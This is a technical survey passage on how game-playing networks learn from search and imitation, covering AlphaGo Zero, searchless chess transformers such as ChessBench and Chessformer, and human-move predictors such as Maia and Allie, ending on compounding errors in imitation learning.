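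In Hex, a search guided by an apprentice's move probabilities won 97 percent of games against the same search without them. Doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search raised its win rate to only 56 percent. Later apprentices, playing without search, beat experts from earlier in training.

Anthony and colleagues also compared Expert Iteration with outcome-trained self-play. They took a network that had learned to imitate a tree search and continued training it either by Expert Iteration or by the policy-gradient method from AlphaGo. Expert Iteration produced stronger policies faster, and its five training runs varied little. They suggest that the search considered several replies to each move, which prevented the policy from adapting too closely to its current opponent.

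This is good evidence about the training signal because both methods used the same architecture and starting network. However, it comes only from Hex on a small board. Anthony and colleagues also measured training time by counting network evaluations, which leaves out the random playouts that the search ran.

### Self-play compared with human games

After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. This result alone is weak evidence about the value of human data, because the two programs also had different architectures. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of architecture by training four architectures on the same two million self-play games and giving each the same search. Residual layers, which add their output to their input, improved the rating by more than 600 Elo points. Combining the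 policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" compares AlphaGo Zero's self-play network after three days of training with a network of the same 20-block architecture trained on human games from KGS. The paper tests both networks on a separate set of professional games.

| Measure on professional games | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
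|---|---|---|
| Moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Mean squared error in predicting results | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The human-trained network predicted moves better than the self-play network but was worse at predicting who would win. Silver and colleagues write in their main text that the human-trained network predicted results better, but the errors in their table show the reverse. Giving both players a 50 percent chance in every position would produce an error of 0.25 on this scale. The self-play network's error was 0.073 lower than that, and the human-trained network's was 0.043 lower.

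With search, the human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-play player was beating it within 24 hours. As in Tesauro's backgammon experiments, the network that agreed more often with experts was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

### What the comparison does not control

Both policies learned to predict moves using cross-entropy, so the comparison cannot show that self-play is better than supervised prediction. They differed mainly in who supplied the moves. The KGS players were amateurs, while AlphaGo Zero's search was stronger than AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. A network trained on human games of that strength, if enough of them existed, might have done much better than the one trained on KGS games.

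The self-play network also learned from more games, 4.9 million, or about 30 times as many as in the KGS data that the original AlphaGo used. Its targets gave a probability for every move, while each human example gave only the move the player chose. When training on human games, Silver and colleagues reduced the weight of the value error to 0.01 to stop the network from memorising the results. In self-play, the value and move-prediction errors had equal weight. This difference in weighting may explain some of the difference in how well the networks predicted results.

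The two networks also differed in the computation behind them, despite equal training time. At 150 moves per game, generating the self-play games took more than a trillion simulations, while the network trained on about 1.4 billion positions. The human games required no simulations. Silver and colleagues had also tuned the search settings for a self-play network, and they do not report tuning them separately for the human-trained one.

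AlphaGo Master used AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm and type of network, but it started from a network trained on human games and kept AlphaGo's handcrafted features and rollouts. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, so human data evidently did not prevent it from becoming extremely strong. It then lost 89–11 to a larger AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days, but this does not show that starting from human data held it back, because the features and rollouts differed too.

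### The network without its search

Silver and colleagues also had the 40-day network play without search, always choosing its most probable move. It reached 3,055 Elo, close to their rating of 3,144 for the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which searched using 176 graphics processors. The full program, with five seconds per move, reached 5,185. Even after 29 million games of learning to predict its own search, the network was 2,130 points weaker without search than with it.

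Part of that gap comes from the longer thinking time. The network was trained on searches that took about 0.4 seconds per move, so the five-second player was stronger than the player that supplied its training targets. The network also has to choose its move after processing the position once, using weights that have to work for every other position too.

A network can fail to learn the right move in a given position even when the target is clear. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found chess puzzles in which Leela Chess Zero's policy network chose the wrong move, although a search would have given the solution almost all of its visits, and therefore almost all of the target.

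## How strong is a chess network that imitates an engine and never searches?

AlphaGo Zero's network learned to predict the results of its own search, but it was more than 2,000 Elo points weaker when it played without searching. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a chess engine's search a much larger network can learn to reproduce. They trained networks to predict the scores that Stockfish calculates by searching many moves ahead, then had the networks play without tree search.

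The largest network trained to imitate Stockfish earned a grandmaster-level rating in online blitz games against people. Based on its tournament rating, it would score only about 9 percent against the version of Stockfish it learned from. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), which uses AlphaZero's method, has networks that match or beat the imitating network without search while using far less computation. The Lc0 networks differ from it in so many ways that the cause of this advantage is hard to isolate.

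### ChessBench

Ruoss and colleagues downloaded 10 million games that people played on the website Lichess in February 2023. The games contained about 530 million distinct positions. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds scoring each position and another 50 milliseconds on each legal move in it, which produced 15.3 billion move scores. Scoring the moves one at a time would have taken 8,864 days. The dataset is public under the name ChessBench.

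Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted them to winning chances with a formula that Lichess uses:

win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn becomes a win percentage of 59, and an advantage of three pawns becomes 75. Every forced checkmate counts as 100 percent, however many moves it takes, and this later made it hard for the networks to finish won games.

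The networks are transformers, whose attention layers let each part of the input draw information directly from any other part. The input is a string of 77 characters that lists the contents of the 64 squares, whose turn it is, and details such as castling rights. The largest network has 270 million weights in 16 layers, and the other two have 136 million and 9 million weights.

A value network of this kind divides the range from 0 to 100 percent into 128 equal bins and gives a probability to each, rather than outputting a single number. A true value of 70 percent falls in the 90th bin. The training target also gives some weight to the neighbouring bins, so training penalizes a near miss less than a large error. During play, the program averages the bins, weighted by their probabilities.

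Memorising positions would not help a network much. In test games from a different month, 14.7 percent of the positions also appeared in the training data, mostly from openings, compared with 1.3 percent in the test set of 10,000 chess puzzles.

### Three targets and how each yields a move

Ruoss and colleagues compared three things a network could learn to predict. In the example from the first section, an engine estimates White's winning chances at 55 percent after move A, 52 percent after B and 70 percent after C.

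An action-value network takes a position and one legal move, and estimates the winning chances after that move. The program queries the network once for each of the moves A, B and C, then plays C because it has the highest estimate.

A state-value network takes only a position as input. The program tries each legal move, gets the network's estimate for the resulting position, and plays the move that gives the opponent the lowest estimated chances. In this example, the opponent's chances after A, B and C are 45, 48 and 30 percent, so the program also plays C.

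The third network learns by behavioural cloning to predict Stockfish's top move. It assigns a probability to every possible move in a single query.

The action-value and state-value methods need one query per legal move, and the average ChessBench position has about 29 legal moves. Both methods count as searchless play because neither builds a tree. But the state-value method uses the rules of chess to step one move ahead, and *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes it as emulating a search of depth 1. The only position an action-value network receives is the one before the move, so it must compute the move's effect internally. The three large networks all use action values.

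### Results without search

Ruoss and colleagues rated the players in a tournament with 400 games between each pair. The ratings have margins of error of 15 to 25 points. A puzzle counts as solved only if the player finds every move of the solution, so a network that finds each move 97 percent of the time would solve about 91 percent of three-move puzzles.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
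|---|---|---|---|
| 9M transformer | None | 2025 | 88.9% |
| 136M transformer | None | 2259 | 94.5% |
| 270M transformer | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy alone | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value alone | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Lc0, policy alone | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Lc0, value alone | None | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Lc0 | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
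| Stockfish 16 (the teacher) | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

The 270M transformer is 412 Elo points below its teacher. It is far stronger than either output of AlphaZero's network used alone, but no stronger than Lc0's policy, which chooses a move with one query, while the transformer needs one query for each legal move. When Lc0 also queries its value network for each legal move, it is 119 points stronger than the transformer, an expected score of about 66 percent.

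Puzzle accuracy is a poor guide to these ratings. The 270M transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, but its rating was 171 points lower. Lc0's policy scored seven percentage points lower on puzzles than the transformer but played equally well. Puzzles usually have one winning line, whereas many positions in a real game have several reasonable moves. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026), further training an Lc0 network on puzzles alone raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9 to 96.8 percent but lowered its playing strength by about 258 Elo points.

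Searchless play isn't necessarily much faster than play with search. On a single TPU chip, the 270M transformer took an average of 57 milliseconds per move. Lc0 with 400 simulations took 116 milliseconds and was 559 Elo points stronger.

### One player, two ratings

The 270M transformer earned a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 in 174 games against people. In 228 other games, nearly all against bots, the same network, choosing moves the same way, earned 2299. If both ratings were on the same scale, a player rated 2895 would score 97 percent against one rated 2299.

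The network's two Lichess ratings, 2299 against bots and 2895 against humans, are probably not on the same scale, because most people on Lichess rarely play bots and the two groups form largely separate pools. Ruoss and colleagues anchored their tournament ratings to the 2299 figure. Using 2895 instead would have raised every rating in the table by 596 points without changing who beats whom.

The paper also suggests two reasons why the network might really do better against people than against bots. People tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on and give the network more chances to spoil a win. Bots may also punish its tactical mistakes more reliably. Players of at least national master strength reviewed its games and described an aggressive style that gave opponents difficult decisions, even when the moves were objectively unsound. In most of its losses to bots, a single tactical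 blunder decided the game.

Ruoss and colleagues call this strength "grandmaster level", though they say the claim holds only against human opponents. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search*, questioned the label and pointed out that the system needed workarounds. In one, Stockfish chose the move when the network rated its top five moves above 99 percent and Stockfish agreed that they were winning. According to an update to the post, Ruoss and colleagues replied that unpublished results showed the bot was as good as described.

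Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster". They note that online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings for players of equal strength, and that no one has tested any of these networks at classical time limits, where players have hours for a game. Blitz also favors a network that doesn't search, because human grandmasters play better with more time to calculate and the network can't use extra time. The rating of 2895 is good evidence that the network is strong at online blitz, but it only weakly supports a claim of grandmaster strength in general.

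### What the smaller experiments found

To compare the three targets, Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers with 9 million parameters on data from one million games. The action-value network solved the most puzzles, but it trained on 1.6 billion examples from those games, while the other two networks had only about 55 million each. They therefore repeated the comparison with 40 million examples for every network. The ratings in the table are relative to behavioural cloning.

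| Target | Puzzles solved, same games | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| State value | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move (behavioural cloning) | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

With equal data, the action-value network's lead of 235 Elo points over the state-value network disappeared. Its lead over behavioural cloning fell by about half, to 252 points, which still gives it an expected score of 81 percent.

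Ruoss and colleagues think behavioural cloning did worse because its targets don't show how much better one move is than another. They suspect that training on a full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, but they did not test this. Anthony and colleagues gained only about 50 points in Hex by training on the search's visit counts instead of its chosen move, though both the game and the teacher were different.

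Another likely cause of behavioural cloning's deficit is that the cloned network chooses a move after one query, while the other two get a separate estimate for every legal move. AlphaZero's and Lc0's networks have both policy and value outputs, so they indicate how much this could matter. AlphaZero was 215 points stronger using its value output than using its policy, and Lc0 was 126 points stronger, even though both policies had learned from full visit counts.

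Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of weights roughly constant. They reasoned that a transformer might spread the repeated steps of a search across its layers, so a deeper network could carry out more of them. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5 percent with 8 layers, 81.3 percent with 16 and 79.5 percent with 32. This suggests that the benefit of depth levels off at about 16 layers, but the deeper networks had to be narrower, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit. The results were also noisy, since a 4-layer network solved fewer puzzles (40.5 percent) than a 2-layer network (54.7 percent).

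Accuracy fell from 83.3 to 49.9 percent when common positions appeared in the training data as often as they do in real games, instead of once each. Giving Stockfish more time to score the moves made little difference. Accuracy was 84.0 percent with 50 milliseconds per move, 85.4 percent with 100 and 83.3 percent with 500. At this size, the network's capacity or training seems to limit performance more than errors in Stockfish's scores do.

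### Lc0's reply

Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) tested the project's own networks on 1,000 Lichess puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800. It reports that the latest networks, choosing moves by value, were significantly stronger than DeepMind's 270M-parameter transformer. The policy of the newest network, BT4, also solved more puzzles with one query per position than the transformer did with a query for every legal move. The developers took the transformer's scores from a chart in the DeepMind paper instead of running it on the same puzzles, and they did not play the networks against each other.

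BT4 is a transformer, while Lc0's earlier networks were convolutional, like AlphaZero's. Each convolutional layer combines information only from neighbouring squares, so information about a piece on h8 needs at least seven layers to reach a1. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024), BT4's policy was 270 Elo points stronger than that of T78, the project's strongest convolutional network, and used about 40 percent less computation.

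Most of this gain came from changes made after the switch to a transformer. The first transformer, BT1, was only 13 points stronger than T78, though it used less than half the computation. BT2 and BT3 added changes designed for chess, and BT4 then roughly doubled the network's size.

### How Chessformer works

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe this design in detail. The network represents the board as 64 tokens, one for each square. In an ordinary attention layer, a square i computes a score for every square j and draws more information from squares with higher scores. Chessformer adds a second term:

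score(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) / √d + b_ij

The vectors q_i and k_j depend on what the network has computed about the two squares, and d is their dimension. The bias b_ij represents how the squares relate on a chessboard. The network computes it by compressing the entire position into a short vector and using that vector to mix learned templates, each a 64 × 64 table of biases. A bishop's square can then draw mainly on information from squares on its diagonals, and the network can weaken connections between distant squares when pawns block the board. The policy output scores a move in a similar way, by comparing a vector for the starting square with a vector for the destination.

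Monroe and colleagues tested the bias on small networks of about four million weights. A network with the bias was 83 Elo points stronger than one that used a learned position label for each square instead, and it solved 64.2 percent of puzzles, compared with 61.0 percent.

Monroe and colleagues trained Chessformer with supervised learning, as in ChessBench, on games that an earlier Lc0 network had played against itself, searching 600 nodes (positions in the tree) per move. Chessformer learned to predict the search's distribution over moves and the result of the game. It played no games of its own during training, so its strength without search comes from distilling a search, as the 270M transformer's does.

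### Strength and computation

Monroe and Chalmers had already tested an earlier Chessformer with 243 million weights. Its policy reached a rating of 2347 after 1,000 games against the 270M transformer. It solved the same share of puzzles as that transformer and used about 33 times less computation per move. Monroe and colleagues then ran a tournament that included the 191M Chessformer, which Lc0 calls BT4, and a convolutional Lc0 network of almost the same size. They fixed the 270M transformer's rating at 2299 to match the earlier scale. Computation is in billions of arithmetic operations per move.

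| Network | Chooses by | Elo | Puzzles solved | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 136M transformer | Action values | 2257 | 92.7% | 215 |
| 270M transformer | Action values | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Convolutional Lc0, 195M | Policy | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
| Convolutional Lc0, 195M | Value | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 |
| Chessformer, 191M | Policy | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Chessformer, 191M | Value | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 |

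Chessformer's policy was rated 75 points above the 270M transformer and used 56 times less computation. The difference in computation is probably larger, because Monroe and colleagues assumed 20 legal moves per position, and ChessBench's average of 29 would make it about 81 times. The rating lead is less certain, since both ratings have margins of error of about 36 points.

The convolutional network came from the same project as Chessformer, but it was weaker than both of the larger Stockfish-trained transformers, even when it chose moves by value. So learning from Lc0's kind of self-play does not by itself make a searchless network stronger than one that imitates Stockfish. The two Lc0 networks differed by 278 points when choosing by policy and 298 by value, which is more than the gap between Chessformer and the 270M transformer.

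Chessformer keeps some of its advantage when both Lc0 networks use search. Over 2,000 games at each of three time limits, Lc0 was 105 to 112 points stronger with Chessformer than with the convolutional network. Versions of Lc0 with Chessformer networks also won three events that included Stockfish in the Top Chess Engine Championship, a series of online computer tournaments.

### Why the comparison cannot identify the better teacher

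Architecture matters, but neither group trained the same one on both Stockfish's scores and Lc0's self-play games. When Ruoss and colleagues trained an AlphaZero-style convolutional network on ChessBench, it solved only 17.3 percent of puzzles, though they did little to tune it. Monroe and colleagues attribute part of the 270M transformer's inefficiency to rotary position encodings, which treat the board as a single line of squares. However, Ruoss and colleagues describe using learned position encodings, so this explanation may rest on a misreading.

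The Lc0 network in the first table, T82, was probably a transformer, although Ruoss and colleagues describe it as convolutional, with 768 filters, 15 blocks and the mish activation function. Lc0's BT3 transformer has 15 layers of width 768 and also uses mish, whereas the convolutional network that Monroe and colleagues tested has 512 filters and 40 blocks. T82's policy rating of 2292 is also closer to Chessformer's 2374 than to the convolutional network's 2096. If T82 was a transformer, the only convolutional network in that table was AlphaZero's, which had 27.6 million weights, about a tenth as many as the largest transformer.

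The networks also differ in their inputs, since Lc0's receive the current position and the previous seven, while the ChessBench networks receive almost no history. The ChessBench networks therefore cannot detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule that set the value of any move causing a third occurrence to 50 percent, but the network still could not anticipate such draws.

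ChessBench's training positions came from games between people of widely varying strength. Monroe and Chalmers used 500 million games between copies of a strong engine, with about 200 positions in each, or roughly 100 billion in total. Engine games may better prepare a network for a tournament against other engines.

Finally, Lc0 may have been the stronger teacher. With 400 simulations, it was rated 147 points higher than the version of Stockfish that scored the ChessBench positions. Giving Stockfish more time did not help the 9M network, but a larger network might have benefited. In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues found that Chessformers reached almost the same strength whether the training games came from convolutional networks or from other Chessformers. They infer that the teacher's strength matters far more than the type of network it uses. The experiment supports the claim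 that the type of network matters little, but it did not vary the teacher's strength.

Ruoss and colleagues point out that their method needs an existing strong engine as its teacher and is unlikely to produce a player much better than that engine. But Lc0's teacher can improve along with its networks, as in Expert Iteration.

### Later results

Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation*, trained a 41M-parameter transformer on five million ChessBench positions. The model learned to place positions with similar winning chances close together in an abstract space, and the program favored moves that led towards the region where its own side had a forced checkmate. Its reported rating of 2593 is higher than any searchless tournament rating above, but it used a narrow search six half-moves deep. With a search of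 two half-moves, it rated 2115. Neither figure is comparable with the tournament ratings, because the researchers measured them against versions of Stockfish limited to set strengths.

Miłosz and colleagues describe Lc0's released Chessformer as the strongest searchless network. They trained it further through self-play without search, and their best version gained about 17 Elo points.

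## What do networks learn from human players of a given strength?

The networks in the previous section imitate programs that play better than any human. Researchers also train networks to imitate ordinary players, including their mistakes. In the first section's chess example, such a network should choose move A 60 percent of the time, even though C is best. These networks tend to play better than the weak players they imitate and worse than the strong ones.

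### Maia

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine networks that predict human chess moves. Each network learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band, from the 1100s to the 1900s. The average Lichess rating was 1525, and about a tenth of players were above 2000. Maia is based on AlphaZero's design but learned from human games instead of self-play.

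The researchers tested every network on 10,000 games from each band. They skipped the first ten half-moves, which players often know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock.

| Network | Players it predicted best | Accuracy on those players |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1200s | 50.8% |
| Maia 1300 | 1400s | 51.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700s | 52.2% |
| Maia 1700 | 1800s | 52.7% |
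| Maia 1900 | 1900s | 52.9% |

Each Maia network's accuracy fell as players' ratings moved away from the band it predicted best. The lowest accuracy, 46 percent, was for Maia 1900 predicting players rated in the 1100s. The best result for any version of Lc0 on any band was also 46 percent, and Stockfish's accuracy ranged from 33 to 41 percent. Weakening an engine did not make it play more like a weaker human. Every depth-limited version of Stockfish predicted strong players better than weak ones, and one mid-strength version of Lc0 matched about 40 percent of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

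An accuracy near 50 percent is better than it sounds. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), which models individual players, notes that a player won't always choose the same move in the same position. In the chess example, even a perfect model of the players predicts only 60 percent of their moves. Some of the remaining error comes from differences between individuals. According to *Matilda* (2026), further training on one player's games raises Maia's accuracy on that player by 4 to 5 percentage points, but requires at least 5,000 games.

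Maia predicts moves without tree search. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a search of ten simulations, accuracy dropped by 5 to 10 percentage points, and more simulations made no further difference.

### One network for every rating

Because Maia's nine networks learned separately, their predictions can be erratic. The network for one rating band may find the right move, the next may blunder, and the one after that may find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that also receives both players' ratings. The network learns a vector for each rating category. *Playing Dumb* (2026) explains that these vectors change how the attention layers process the same board features. Maia-2 was trained on 169 million games at the "rapid" time limit, which gives each player 8 to 15 minutes.

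Averaged over three groups of players, Maia-2 predicted 53.25 percent of moves, compared with 51.39 percent for Maia 1500, the best single Maia network. But the original Maia networks were meant to be matched to the player. Picking the best one for each group gives an average of 52.43 percent, which cuts Maia-2's lead from 1.9 points to 0.8. When trained only on Maia's training data, the Maia-2 design scored 52.74 percent.

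Consistency improved much more. In 27 percent of positions, the probability Maia-2 assigned to the correct move rose with every step up in rating, compared with 1 percent for Maia. Changing the rating of the player to move changed the predicted move in at most 22 percent of positions, and changing the opponent's rating changed it in at most 6 percent. Most predicted moves are therefore the same for weak and strong players.

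Monroe and colleagues built the latest version, Maia-3, using Lc0's Chessformer design. It trained on Lichess blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025, resampled so that all skill levels appeared equally often. *Matilda* calls it the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. Instead of categories, Maia-3 uses a mixture of two learned vectors, one "weak" and one "strong". *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) gives the formula for a rating k:

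e_k = γ × e_weak + (1 − γ) × e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k)/5000

A rating of 1500 is thus 70 percent weak and 30 percent strong.

### Imitators compared with their teachers

A network that predicts a player's moves well doesn't necessarily play at that player's level. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) compares the Lichess ratings of the Maia networks with those of the players they imitate. The weakest Maias appeared to be stronger than their players. But the networks' ratings rose much less than the ratings of the players they were trained on, and Maia 1900 was hundreds of Elo points weaker than players rated in the 1900s. It kept up only in bullet games, where people have about a minute for all their moves and must rely on intuition. Similarly, Go networks that imitate masters had not risen above mid-expert level on online servers.

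Two opposing effects could produce this pattern. A network that always plays its most probable move avoids many of the random mistakes that individual players make, and this helps most when the players are weak. But strong players also calculate, and a network may copy the results of their calculations imperfectly.

### Outplaying the teachers by voting

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied the first effect directly, defining transcendence as a model performing better than every expert whose data it learned from. Its ChessFormer models are unrelated to Lc0's Chessformer. Each is a transformer with 50 million weights that predicts the next character in the written record of a game. Its input doesn't include the board or the rules, and it can infer the players' strength only from their moves.

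Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained three models on Lichess games from 2023, limited to players rated at most 1000, 1300 or 1500. They rated each model on 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, which they had calibrated against Maia bots on Lichess. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most probable move, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. ChessFormer 1500 did not surpass the strongest players in its training data. Because these ratings depend on a chain of bots, ChessFormer 1300's lead of about 200 points over the strongest players it learned from is less certain than ChessFormer 1000's lead of more than 400.

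Low temperature is essential to the explanation. Suppose the training data come equally from k players, and player i chooses move y in position x with probability f_i(y|x). A model that fits the data perfectly learns their average:

f(y|x) = (1/k) × Σ f_i(y|x)

Sampling from this average is like picking a player at random for each move. The expected quality of the move is the players' average, so it cannot exceed the best player's. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the most common move, until the model in effect plays the move that would win a vote among the players.

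Suppose three players each find the best move in a position 40 percent of the time and blunder the other 60 percent. If each has a different favourite blunder, the average of their choices gives the best move 40 percent and each blunder 20 percent. If all three prefer the same blunder, that blunder gets 60 percent. The table gives the model's chance of playing the best move.

| Temperature | Three different blunders | One shared blunder |
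|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The vote can select a move that each player misses more often than not, as long as the players blunder in different ways. If they make the same blunder, the vote makes the model worse than any of the players it learned from. The network in the first section that always plays A has this problem, because most of the players it learned from make the same mistake.

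Voting can also combine different skills. Suppose one player always finds the best move in openings but plays endgames at random, and another does the reverse. In an opening with 20 legal moves, averaging their move probabilities gives the best move 52.5 percent and every other move 2.5 percent, so a model that learns this average plays both phases well at low temperature. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes later work that uses the term "skill generalization" for this effect and "skill denoising" for averaging out errors.

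Lowering ChessFormer 1000's temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, though the gain was above five points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 29.6 percent of the time, up from 22.6 percent. Avoiding a few blunders can decide a game, so a small average gain per move can still raise the model's rating considerably.

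### Does diversity explain why the strongest model failed?

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that ChessFormer 1500 failed to surpass its teachers because their play was less varied. They measured variety by the entropy of the moves people chose in a position:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a) / log₂(number of legal moves)

The normalized entropy of the moves played in a position is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. Average entropy fell as the rating limit rose from 1000 to 1300 and then to 1500. These results suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes.

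The trend fits the theory, but the evidence is thin. It covers three datasets and only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which leaves out most of the middlegame. Entropy also cannot distinguish varied blunders from a choice among several good moves. The first two models stopped at about 1500 and the third didn't pass it, so all three may have reached the limit of a small network that plays without seeing the board.

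The paper says that averaging out errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not. Averaging works like a vote among the players, so it can only choose moves that they already make often enough.

### Adding search without losing the human style

To test whether search could supply the calculation that imitation misses, Jacob and colleagues gave the Maia networks a tree search of 50 simulations. The search used the networks' predicted probabilities of human moves as priors and their estimates of the result as values. They call this "KL-regularized" search, after the KL penalty that Grill and colleagues had identified for departing from the prior. In their method, staying close to the human policy is a goal in itself.

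The constant c in the selection rule controls how much weight the search gives the human policy relative to its own estimates of winning chances. Suppose the human policy gives two moves probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. With 50 simulations, the search will prefer the second move only if that move's estimated winning chances are higher by about 14 percentage points when c is 10, 3 points when c is 2, and less than 1 point when c is 0.5.

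| Network | Players | No search | Best with search | Search with c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1100s | 51.1% | 51.3% (c = 5) | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500 | 1500s | 52.4% | 52.9% (c = 5) | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900s | 53.2% | 54.3% (c = 2) | 52.4% |
| Go network | Professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% (c = 2) | 57.1% |

With a suitable c, search predicted human moves better than no search, whereas McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search made prediction worse. Accuracy here also fell below the no-search figure when c was 0.5, so their search may have given too little weight to the human policy. Their ten simulations would also have produced very coarse visit counts.

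Search also made the network much stronger. At c = 2, Maia 1900 with search won 88 percent of its games against the same network without search when both sampled moves at temperature 1. At a temperature of 0.3, which already removes many random mistakes, it still won 86 percent, a lead of about 317 Elo points. Most of the gain therefore did not come from the averaging that helped ChessFormer. Jacob and colleagues did not test the searching networks against people, but a gain of this size could close much of the gap between Maia 1900 and the players it imitates. They also applied the idea to the board game Diplomacy.

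### Searching for as long as a person would think

People calculate harder on some moves than on others. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a transformer designed to reflect this variation, with 355 million weights trained on 91 million human blitz games. Given the moves so far and the players' ratings, Allie predicts the next move, how many seconds a person would take over it, and the result of the game.

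Without search, Allie predicted 55.7 percent of human moves, while the Maia network closest to each player's rating predicted 51.6 percent of the same moves. GPT-3.5, a language model not built for chess, predicted 53.7 percent. Doubling Allie's size helped only slightly, so its developers think Allie is limited more by the supply of human games than by its size.

During play, an added tree search runs simulations in proportion to the predicted thinking time, averaging 50 per move. If the average prediction were five seconds, a recapture predicted to take one second would get 10 simulations, and a decision predicted to take 20 seconds would get 200.

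Several versions of Allie, along with Maia, played 7,483 Lichess games against 2,412 people rated from 1000 to 2600. With adaptive search, Allie's strength differed from its opponents' by an average of 49 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of 57 percent for the stronger side. Against players rated about 2500, this version matched its opponents' strength much more closely than the version without search or one that spread the same total number of simulations evenly. Allie had learned only from human games, so its search did not use values from a stronger engine. These results concern only strength, and a program can match a player's rating without choosing similar moves.

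### What does search reveal about missing calculation?

If imitation networks lack human calculation, search should help most in predicting the moves of players who calculate more. The experiments of Jacob and colleagues fit this well. The gain from search rose from 0.2 percentage points for Maia 1100 to 1.1 for Maia 1900, and each network gained more when predicting players rated above its own band. The gain also grew with thinking time. For Maia 1900, it was 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes per player plus 15 seconds per move, although the second figure has a standard error of about 0.6.

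However, besides looking ahead, the search uses the network's value output, which Maia's move prediction does not, and runs the network on up to 50 positions instead of one. Some of the gain might come from comparing the values of the positions one move ahead, as the searchless players in the previous section do. Jacob and colleagues did not test how much of the gain depends on searching further ahead.

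The missing skill may also reflect the limits of the Maia networks. Without search, Allie beat Maia's accuracy by 4.1 points, more than search added to any Maia network, although Allie is also far larger and trained on more games. A network that doesn't search can therefore learn more from human games than Maia did. Some of what Allie learned beyond Maia could be the ability to work out future moves internally, but better recognition of familiar patterns would also raise accuracy.

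*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* shows that raising the rating in Maia-3, with all the weights fixed, makes the network draw on deeper attention layers. The extra layers could let it calculate further ahead, but they could equally be detecting subtler features of the current position.

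## What happens when an imitating network leaves the positions it was trained on?

In a game, a network's own moves help decide which positions come next. A mistake can lead an imitating network into a position that its teacher would never have reached. It has trained less on such positions, so it is more likely to make another mistake. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the positions a network trained on and those it meets in play.

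### How errors compound

Suppose a cloned network plays 40 moves in a game and departs from its teacher's choice 1 percent of the time in positions the teacher reaches. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent, and the expected number is 40 × 0.01 = 0.4. But this expected number assumes the network is as accurate after an error as before it. In the worst case, it gets every move wrong after its first error, and the expected number rises to 7.2.

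Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such compounding can grow with the square of the game's length. Their bound is:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

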